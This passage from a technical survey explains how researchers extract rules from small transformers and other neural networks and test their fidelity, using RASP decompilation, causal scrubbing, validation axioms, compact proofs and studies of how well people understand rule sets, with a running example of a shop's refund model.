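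Next they try to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. The primitives for `select` include "the key equals the query" and "the key is one position before the query". Those for MLPs include passing the input through unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. They keep a replacement if the program still matches the model well enough. If no primitive fits a table, an optimiser pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, the researchers examine what the MLP does with sample inputs.

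Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs, so people still had to interpret most operations using heat maps and examples.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every scored position. It is a strict form of fidelity, since one different token in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch. A successful program may still differ from the model on up to 10% of inputs.

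### A program that copies a list

One of the clearest programs comes from a model with two layers and one attention head in each. The model copies lists in which no number repeats. Given 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it writes the four numbers again and then an end marker. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select(key position == query position − 1)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)        the previous token
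3. s2 = select(key's a1 == current token)
4. a2 = aggregate(s2, token)        the token to write next
5. logits1 = project(a2)            favour that token
6. logits2 = project(constant)      favour the end marker otherwise
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the model has already written 14 and 23:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
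| `a1` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token, at position 7, is 23. Line 3 looks for a position where `a1` is 23 and finds position 3. Line 4 copies the token from there, which is 6, and line 5 makes 6 the most likely next token. The tables for lines 1 and 3 treat special tokens differently, so that the separator leads to the first number in the list. After the last number, nothing is left to copy, and line 6 makes the program write the end marker.

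This is the induction circuit, and the pipeline found it without a person looking for it. Lines 1 to 3 are the detector, and lines 4 and 5 are the executor. The program uses variables, so the rule applies to any number at any position. A circuit diagram drawn position by position would need a connection to every place where the matching number might be.

The rule depends on the numbers being unique. If 23 appeared twice in the original list, line 3 would find both places, and `a2` would mix the two numbers that followed.

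The finished program had a match accuracy of 94%. Huang and colleagues also report that the program copied nearly 100% of lists correctly, and that the model was right at least 99% of the time at every length they tested. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the program and the model produce the same output whenever both copy a list correctly.

In a harder version of the task, numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers cannot, so the model has to match two numbers at a time. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such model at two points in its training. After 3,300 steps, it made two separate matches and added their scores. Later, it used an MLP to combine three neighbouring numbers into one variable and matched on that. Its accuracy had hardly changed, so a performance test would not have revealed the new mechanism. An auditor who relies on an extracted program should record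 which version of the model it describes.

### Which models could be decompiled

Earlier theoretical work proposed that transformers learn to handle inputs longer than those in their training data if a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues therefore expected to find short programs in models that generalise to longer inputs, and only in those. They trained models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and kept the model that generalised best for each task.

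There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of permitted strings, and the model has to predict which symbols may come next. The table counts tasks and languages by whether the best model was at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs:

| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
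| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying lists with repeats, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even. The models for five languages generalised but could not be decompiled, because fixed scaling factors changed their behaviour too much. One of these languages was brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. Success may therefore depend on the particular trained model as well as the task.

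The largest reduction in length came from models that find the most frequent letter in a string. Their program averages the tokens, which gives each letter's share of the string, and uses the shares as scores for the answer. The translations of a one-layer model (56 lines) and the four-layer model (16,201,616 lines) both reduced to equivalent three-line programs.

The program for brackets nested at most four deep is a set of condition-action rules:

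```
IF  opened − closed < 4   THEN allow "("
IF  opened > closed       THEN allow ")"
IF  opened = closed       THEN allow the string to end
```

Like the bracket-depth circuit in the sparse code model, which failed on long lists, the program has each bracket's share of the tokens and not its count. It avoids the problem by using the start marker, which occurs exactly once. In a text of *n* tokens with *a* opening and *b* closing brackets, the first condition is

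$$\frac{a}{n} - \frac{b}{n} < 4 \cdot \frac{1}{n}$$

where 1/*n* is the start marker's share. The length cancels out, leaving *a* − *b* < 4. No primitive fitted the MLP that makes these comparisons, so the researchers inferred the rules from its behaviour on sample inputs. The program matched the model on 99% of test strings.

Huang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on chance by training ten models with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks where decompilation had worked. They could decompile 56 of the 80 models, including all ten for sorting and all ten for finding the most frequent letter, but only one for counting. The link with generalisation was weaker than in the main results. The team could not decompile at least three models that generalised, but could decompile at least three that did not.

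These repeated runs also provide evidence about consistency, one of the criteria from the 1995 survey. The ten models for finding the most frequent letter had seven different circuits after pruning, but all gave the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step. Nine models for copying a list in reverse gave four different programs.

Replacing parts of a program with primitives sometimes made it less faithful. Match accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for one model that takes three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts. Both programs ended up below the researchers' threshold, although each task also has a program from another model that stays above it. On average, the published programs matched their models on 95% of inputs.

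Huang and colleagues also took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest ones, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. They could then decompile three of the six.

### Checking a program that theory prescribes

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, worked in the other direction. They started with a program from theory and tested whether a trained transformer contained it. The task is to add one to a binary number with *n* bits, so that 0111 becomes 1000. A bit changes only if all the bits to its right are 1. For output bit *k*, the program is

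$$c_k = b_{k+1} \wedge b_{k+2} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad y_k = b_k \oplus c_k$$

where $b_k$ is the input bit, $c_k$ is the carry, ∧ means "and", and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The last bit always has a carry of 1. According to the theory, an attention head should fetch $b_k$, an MLP should compute $c_k$, and a later MLP should combine them.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer and used a refined form of activation patching to look for a single direction in the activations for each of the three values. They then swapped only the signal along that direction between two inputs. For example, the program turns 0110 into 0111, so the first output bit is 0. If the transformer follows the program, replacing the first bit's carry with the one from input 0111 should change that output bit to 1.

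The score is the share of swaps that produce the output the program predicts, and chance is 50%. For 16-bit numbers, each value scored highest where the theory placed it:

| Value | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Input bit | first attention layer | 98% |
| Carry | first MLP | 96% |
| Output bit | second MLP | 97% |

The controls support this result. When Lu and colleagues replaced ⊕ in the program with "and" or "or", the score for the output bit fell to 52–54%. An untrained transformer scored about 50% on all three values. The lowest of the three scores for a one-layer transformer was 61%, which fits the theory's requirement for two stages. The full model's scores stayed at 95% or above for numbers of up to 24 bits.

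Simple classifiers read all three values from the activations with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping signals along the classifiers' directions produced the predicted output only 68% to 82% of the time. Here too, the classifiers read the values without locating the signal the model mainly uses.

The result for the carry is the most informative of the three, because the carry is an intermediate value that the model never outputs. The result for the output bit is the least informative, because a swap after the last MLP is almost the same as swapping the answer.

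The transformer also learned the steps in the order the program needs them. The scores for the input bit, the carry and the output bit rose around training steps 14,500, 16,000 and 17,200, respectively. The transformer had memorised its training examples after about 1,800 training steps but did not handle new numbers reliably until about step 18,600.

The controls show that this kind of test can reject a proposed program. But someone has to propose the program first, and no theory provides one for most of what a language model does.

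### What is untested for language models

Neither study tested a language model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe an entire language model, because the training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as a reason to think so.

Finding such sub-programs would require changing the method. It handles models like GPT-2, which give every position its own learned vector, but most current language models represent position differently. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle, because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work with fixed scaling factors with little loss in performance. But an auditor would then be examining a modified model and have to check the results against the original.

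Scale is a larger problem. By Huang and colleagues' formula, the exact translation of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would have about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them out, but the study's largest models had four layers. The tables would also be much bigger. The vocabularies in the study had at most about 150 ordinary tokens, whereas a `select` table for a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion entries.

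The tasks in both studies also had a clear set of valid inputs. For the shop's model, an analyst would have to decide which messages a refund program has to match, then separate that program from everything else the model does with the same heads and MLPs. Lu and colleagues note that researchers have already used their swapping method on large language models, but leave open whether each value would still occupy a single direction in a network that has learned many tasks.

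## How to test whether a rule is true of the model

The programs decompiled from small transformers agreed with their models on 95% of inputs on average, but that figure doesn't show what the other 5% have in common. If those are the inputs the model gets wrong, a program can match the model closely overall and still fail to reproduce the mistakes an auditor most needs to find.

### Copying the model's mistakes

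Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that fidelity and accuracy often conflict. When a network gets a test case wrong, a rule set can repeat the network's answer, which raises fidelity, or give the correct answer, which raises accuracy, but it cannot do both. Rules with perfect fidelity have the same accuracy as the network. Zhou's group had developed an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. The four criteria from the 1995 survey offered no reason to prefer either setting.

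Zhou argues that someone using the network as a tool to get a readable and accurate classifier can ignore fidelity, while someone trying to understand the network can ignore accuracy. For the second person, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

An auditor has the second goal and needs more than a single fidelity score to meet it. Suppose the shop's model decides whether to approve refunds and is wrong about 50 of 1,000 messages. One set of rules follows the shop's written policy and is always right, so it disagrees with the model on exactly those 50. Another set repeats all 50 mistakes but disagrees with the model on 50 other messages. Both have a fidelity of 95%, but only the second, with an accuracy of 90%, shows the auditor what the model does wrong. The MofN rules for promoters were closer to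 the first set, since they did not repeat most of the network's errors. An auditor therefore also needs a separate fidelity score for the cases that the model gets wrong.

### Rare behaviour

Overall fidelity also says little about rare behaviour. Suppose the model approves a refund above the shop's limit in reply to one message in 1,000, and an analyst tests three rules for predicting this on 100,000 messages:

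| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Fidelity | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.90% | 0% | undefined |
| Broad | 90 | 10 | 900 | 99.09% | 90% | 9% |
| Narrow | 60 | 40 | 0 | 99.96% | 60% | 100% |

The broad rule would let an auditor find 90 of the 100 bad approvals by reading 990 messages, yet it has lower fidelity than the rule that never fires. The narrow rule has the highest fidelity but misses 40 of the bad approvals. These differences are visible in recall and precision on the rare behaviour, but not in fidelity.

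Measuring precision and recall requires enough rare cases, and a random sample of 1,000 messages contains only one on average. If a rule catches all 20 cases in a test, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 100 out of 100, the lower limit rises to 97%. An analyst can find more cases by searching for likely triggers, but recall measured on those cases applies only to the kinds of trigger the search can find. Precision still has to be measured on ordinary messages.

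### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A rule may also fit the inputs an analyst derived it from but fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by comparing small transformers with simplified copies. They did not extract rules, but rule extraction often relies on the same simplifications. One simplification replaces each query and key vector in an attention head with the nearest cluster centre, much as researchers have done with the states of recurrent networks. Another keeps only the few directions in which these vectors vary most. A third makes the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring token.

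The first models had two layers with one head each. They were trained on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They had to choose the right closing bracket when the opening one was at least ten positions earlier. They did this almost perfectly on new arrangements of brackets, and were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

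Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention. A copy that kept only four directions made the same predictions as the model on nearly 100% of strings with familiar arrangements, but differed considerably on new ones. The main directions recorded coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the model used on harder strings. Giving all the attention to one token caused the opposite error. That copy matched the model except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so an auditor who relied on it would expect the model to succeed in cases where it fails.

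Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Copies with one simplified head agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which appears to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

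The clusters and directions came from 1,000 training sequences. A more varied sample might have narrowed some of the gaps but might not have closed them, because a feature can be important for unusual inputs and still account for little of the variation between vectors. A rule that refers to the few strongest features has the same weakness. It therefore helps to keep some kinds of input, such as another language or much longer messages, out of the extraction entirely and to report results on them separately.

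Testing a rule on more inputs can't show whether the model reaches its answers by the steps in the rule. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between the ways of reaching them. One common measure of internal fidelity compares which inputs the rules and the model each depend on most. An analyst who has a circuit can test the steps directly.

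### Causal scrubbing

Activation patching changes the signal that a rule describes and checks whether the output changes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by an AI safety group in 2022, describes a test that changes everything else. The analyst writes the explanation as a graph of steps and pairs each step with a part of the model. Working back from the output, the algorithm makes every replacement that the explanation allows:

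- If a part computes a named value, its activity can come from any other input with the same value.
- If the explanation treats a signal as irrelevant, its activity can come from an input chosen at random.

If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before when signals that the explanation implies are interchangeable are replaced with one another. For the shop's rule, the test could replace the refund feature's activity on one refund message with its activity on any other refund message, and replace every other signal that reaches the first word of the reply with signals from unrelated messages. If the model also depends on "thank", the replacements will mix messages that contain the word with messages that don't, and performance will drop.

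The developers tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. They scaled the score so that the intact model had 100% and a model tested against shuffled labels had 0%. Their explanation named three important heads. When they specified where two of the heads got their information, the model kept 88% of its performance. Doing so for only the third head left 84%, and doing so for all three left 72%. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass.

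The standard account of induction did much worse, recovering 35% of the performance in a two-layer model on text where induction is likely to help. The score reached 86% after the researchers let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave its query and value more sources of information, and treated three earlier heads as special cases. The simple induction rule therefore only partly describes what these heads do.

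There is no agreed pass mark. One of the developers wrote a few months later of being "pretty confused" about what such percentages mean. A perfect score isn't conclusive either, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates with artificial examples. In one of them, a program adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. A false explanation claims that the program ignores this number, which allows the test to replace it:

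| Real last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 1 or −1 | the same | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers all of the performance. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends examining individual inputs instead of averages. The example also repeats the confusion that Zhou described, because it scores the scrubbed program against the correct answer. If it scored the scrubbed program against the original program's output, agreement would be only 50%, and the false explanation would fail.

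Causal scrubbing can miss exceptions to a rule. If part of the model suppresses the rule in certain situations, that part only hurts performance on inputs where the rule works. Leaving it out of the explanation can then raise the score on those inputs without revealing that an exception exists. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. If every refund message in the sample is angry, a detector for anger will pass as a detector for refunds.

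The test gives a single score for a whole explanation on a chosen set of inputs. The compute it needs depends on the number of paths through the explanation, which can grow exponentially with the explanation's size.

### Checking every step

Causal scrubbing compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the values in between. They divide the model and the extracted program into the same number of stages. For each stage, the analyst supplies one function that reads the model's activations as symbols, such as "this clause is *a* or *b*", and another that turns symbols back into activations. Four requirements, which they call axioms, then apply to every stage:

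| Axiom | What the analyst runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | one stage of the program, starting from symbols read from the model | the symbols read from the model after that stage |
| Prefix equivalence | the program from the input up to that stage | the symbols read from the model after that stage |
| Component replaceability | the model, with the program doing that stage | the model's final output |
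| Prefix replaceability | the model, with the program doing everything up to that stage | the model's final output |

The prefix versions matter because errors build up. If each of ten stages is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, each stage is 99% accurate, but the whole program can fail on 10% of inputs. The layer-by-layer M-of-N rules for image classifiers had only the easier component test.

Testing each axiom gives an error rate ε, the share of test inputs on which the two sides differ. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so even a perfect match on 80,000 inputs gives an ε of 0.004% rather than zero.

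The main example is a two-layer transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "*a* or not *b*", and up to five variables. The model is right 99.76% of the time. The extracted program first splits the formula into clauses. Then 34 neurons test the clauses against the 32 possible ways of making the variables true or false. Finally, the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

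The first stage matched perfectly when the order within a clause didn't count, but replacing the model's first layer with the program's version still changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. For the neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules. In the simple set, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other set uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

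| Error rate | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Predicting the final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple rules predict the answer better but describe the neurons much less accurately, so a test of outputs alone would favour the less faithful description. The neuron figures are strict, because getting even one of the 34 neurons wrong counts as an error.

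The rules count a neuron as active above 0.5, but when the program replaced this stage and its symbols had to be turned back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2. Without this increase, up to 24.9% of the model's answers changed under the decision trees and 13.5% under the simple rules. The neurons' real values evidently carry information that the labels "active" and "inactive" leave out.

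Results can also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier explanation of a model that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The explanation's second stage matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values with the same later effects as equal. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the error bound was 100%. An auditor needs to know which definition an analyst used before comparing error rates.

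These checks only require running the model and the program on an unlabeled test set. The guarantee is statistical and applies to inputs from the same distribution as the test set. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary for a valid explanation, but not always sufficient.

### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every possible input. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input and record the results, but this usually takes too much compute. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an explanation of the model to shorten the proof. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A good explanation leaves out little, so it should give a shorter proof, a tighter bound on performance, or both.

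They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is short. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each one computes an accuracy that the model is certain to reach:

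| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation, with careful handling of averages | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without that handling | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first. It uses the fact that attention averages its inputs, so if the model is right on sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the sequences that combine them. The shorter proofs avoid checking even these sequences one by one, but they lose accuracy because they ignore small signals that the explanation leaves out.

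A model can perform well and still have a low bound. All the models were nearly perfect, and the gap between the 70.2% bound and the 99.92% accuracy measures what the explanation and the proof fail to capture. Gross and colleagues found that one family of proofs, which assumes that attention depends on a single direction, tended to give tighter bounds for models that fit the assumption better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together.

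These proofs bound the model's accuracy, but an auditor wants fidelity, which is how often the rule agrees with the model. In this task the two are equal, because the rule "output the largest number" is always correct. For other rules, the analyst would have to prove a bound on fidelity itself, which the method allows because it works with any formally specified score.

A failed proof can also expose a wrong explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that other researchers had claimed to understand. Their explanations had missed much of the internal structure. A new explanation gave good bounds for a large share of the networks, but it did not fit many of the rest.

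The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors multiply. Gross and colleagues approximated a product of several matrices with little error when they treated it as a whole. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the error became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing.

In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addressed another obstacle, which is that people had to write each proof by hand. It outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. The error bound at layer *l* depends on the bound at the layer before:

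$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

$K_l$ is the most that layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_l$ is the error that the crosscoder's description of that layer adds. If every layer can triple a difference, an error in the first layer can grow 81-fold over the next four. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bound was useful within a single MLP layer but guaranteed nothing about the whole model.

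Part of $\tau_l$ arises because several features act on the same neuron at once, which a list of single-feature rules ignores. With an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Training with a penalty on such overlaps raised this to 63%. This suggests that analysts can train features to suit simple rules, though stronger penalties made the crosscoder less accurate.

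### Guarantees for a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, limit their proofs to inputs close to a known one. They place a copy of a circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs across a continuous region around the known input. A second version of the test covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take on inputs from that region. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input.

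They also prove, in several senses of different strength, that their circuits contain nothing superfluous. Suppose a circuit computes *x* ⊕ *y* ⊕ *y*, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Removing either *y* changes the result, but removing both does not, because the result always equals *x*. Two conditions in a rule could be redundant in the same way. Guaranteeing that no single component can be removed takes a number of verifier calls that grows with the square of the network's size, and it still would not detect this pair.

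A small region around an image contains similar images, but text changes a word at a time, so *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) used paraphrases as the similar inputs. In one example, the strongest features on a request about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a slight rewording they concerned workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the 20 strongest features before and after one word was replaced with a synonym had an average overlap of 0.37, or about 11 shared features. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced the overlap to 0.13, or about five shared features. GPT-2's transcoders were much more stable, with overlaps of 0.79 for synonyms and 0.54 for full rewrites.

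Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from the model's activations when the input changes. Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to lower this bound reduced it by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive the changes. Their verifier can't follow a set of paraphrases through the whole model, so they built a separate region at each layer from the activations of altered inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed similar certificates for attention that can show whether the most-attended tokens stay the same throughout a region.

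A rule can be true even when its features are unstable. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, so some of the instability comes from the model itself. If the refund feature switches off after a rewording and the apology also disappears, the shop's rule still holds, but if the apology remains, the rule has missed a cause. An auditor should therefore check the feature and the behaviour together on every paraphrase.

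### What to report with a rule

A full set of tests for the shop's rule could produce a record like this one, with invented figures:

```
RULE          if the message contains "refund", the reply begins with "Sorry"
MODEL         version 3, with feature dictionary B
INPUTS        10,000 random customer messages in English, up to 200 words
HITS          180 (rule and model both give "Sorry")
MISSES        20 (only the model does)
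FALSE ALARMS  30 (only the rule does)
MODEL ERRORS  25 unwarranted apologies, 20 of them predicted by the rule
NEW INPUTS    500 paraphrases: 40 hits, 15 misses, 5 false alarms
CAUSAL TEST   removing the feature's signal closes 75% of the gap between
              "Sorry" and "Thanks", and adding it restores 60%
EXCEPTIONS    "thank" makes an apology less likely
UNTESTED      other languages, longer messages
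```

Counts are more useful than percentages because an auditor can adapt them to other conditions. On these messages, the rule's precision is 180 out of 210, or 86%. Suppose another shop uses the same model, but its customers get apologies a tenth as often. If the rule is otherwise equally reliable, 10,000 messages there would produce about 18 hits and 31 false alarms, for a precision of only 37%.

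## Whether people can understand and use extracted rules

A record of an extracted rule is useful only if the reader can apply the rule correctly and notice when it is wrong. For most of the field's history, researchers counted the rules rather than testing this by giving them to people and watching what they did.

### Counting rules and conditions

El Mekkaoui and colleagues define comprehensibility by size, measured as the number of rules, the number of conditions in each or the rules' average length. Researchers also use size as the measure well beyond neural networks. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, cite many rule learners that do so, including one whose developers aimed to maximise comprehensibility "by minimizing the number of rules and the number of conditions".

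A short description can be hard to use, even though its size is easy to measure and an algorithm can optimise it without human input. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who imagined one-sentence directions that nobody would want to follow: take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents.

Shorter rules also tend to be less faithful, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez found when they increased the penalty on rule length for one unit of an image classifier. Their curve shows how many errors each simplification adds, but not which version a person would apply most reliably, because nobody tested the rules with people.

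Johansson, König and Niklasson's extraction method, G-REX, evolves candidate rules over many generations and scores each one on its agreement with the network, minus a penalty for length. In *The Truth is in There*, they used it to predict from weekly advertising spending whether unusually many people would think of a given make of car. The rules were compact, some with only four conditions, and on average about as accurate as the networks.

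But similar accuracy does not establish fidelity. In one of the two tests for Hyundai, the networks were right in 74% of the 50 test weeks and the extracted rule in 94%. They must have disagreed in at least ten weeks, so the rule's fidelity was at most 80%. The rule was one of the best in the study by size and accuracy, but it describes the networks rather badly.

### Tables, trees and rules

The same logic can be easier or harder to follow depending on its format. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) measured how accurately, quickly and confidently inexperienced users answered questions about models in these three formats. Users were most accurate with decision tables, and preferred them. Larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, and the researchers proposed that beyond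 some size a model has little practical use. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study, and that the results might partly be due to users not knowing the subject.

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the result for each. The shop's rule would look like this:

| Message contains "refund" | Message contains "thank" | Apology more likely? |
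|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| no | either | no |

Every message fits exactly one row, so the reader never has to work out which of two matching rules takes priority. But each added condition can double the number of rows, so ten conditions can need 1,024.

People do seem to have trouble with rules that are ranked by priority. In a 2016 experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones do.

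### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, changed one property of a rule set at a time. To stop people from relying on what they already knew, they wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. One line read "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". Participants answered three kinds of question:

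- **Simulation:** given the alien's situation, what would the system recommend?
- **Verification:** does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- **Counterfactual:** if one fact about the situation changed, would the recommendation still be right, or still be wrong?

An auditor would ask the same questions about the shop's model. For simulation, the auditor would predict the reply to a message, and for verification, check a reply against the rule. A counterfactual question might be whether the apology would disappear if the customer had written "thank".

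The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They kept only those who got a full set of three practice questions right, which left between 52 and 70 per experiment. The rule sets had two to ten lines, apart from any definitions. The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Food version |
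|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each action | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts added by far the most time. Going from one to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both versions, while the effect of repetition was not significant in either. According to the published p-values, the effects of lines and terms passed the corrected threshold only in the medicine version, although the paper's text lists the food version instead.

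None of these changes had a reliable effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why harder rules slowed people down instead of making them less accurate. When they tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. The type of question did affect accuracy. Counterfactual questions, which an auditor asks to learn what would have changed a decision, were the hardest of the three types. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation.

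Circuit rules usually define an intermediate term once, such as "the refund feature is active", and then use it in other rules. Lage and colleagues expected named concepts to help, but participants were faster when the full condition appeared wherever it applied, even though this made the lines longer (fourth row of the table). This is possibly because a reader who meets a name has to look in two places.

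The result may not extend to large rule sets. Each concept appeared only twice, and every question required the reader to work through all the concepts. The hand-built network that DeepRED described takes 14 rules to express with intermediate terms and 128 without them, and people seem very unlikely to be faster with the 128. Lage and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schmid and colleagues where intermediate terms sometimes made people faster, provided they could recognise what the terms meant. An analyst could use named features sparingly, choose familiar names, and let the reader click on a name to see its definition in place.

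### Why people believe a rule

People can apply a rule correctly without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. They tested whether shorter rules are more plausible.

They generated pairs of rules that reached the same conclusion and covered similar numbers of cases, one short and one long. One pair concerned edible mushrooms. The short rule had a single condition, about the mushroom's smell. The long one required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores. In the first experiment, 258 online workers gave 1,002 judgements of which rule in a pair was more plausible, on a five-point scale. The correlations below (Kendall's τ) run from −1 to 1, and a positive number means that people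 preferred longer rules:

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a quiz on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and showed no clear preference for the other two subjects. Nowhere did they prefer shorter ones.

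The last column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether people preferred longer rules because they misread "and". In ordinary English, "friends and colleagues" usually means people who are either, while "and" in a rule means that both conditions hold. Someone who reads it the first way will think that an extra condition makes a rule apply more widely. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore added entry questions that only someone who understood the logical meaning could answer. The preference for longer rules then disappeared for cities but persisted for mushrooms.

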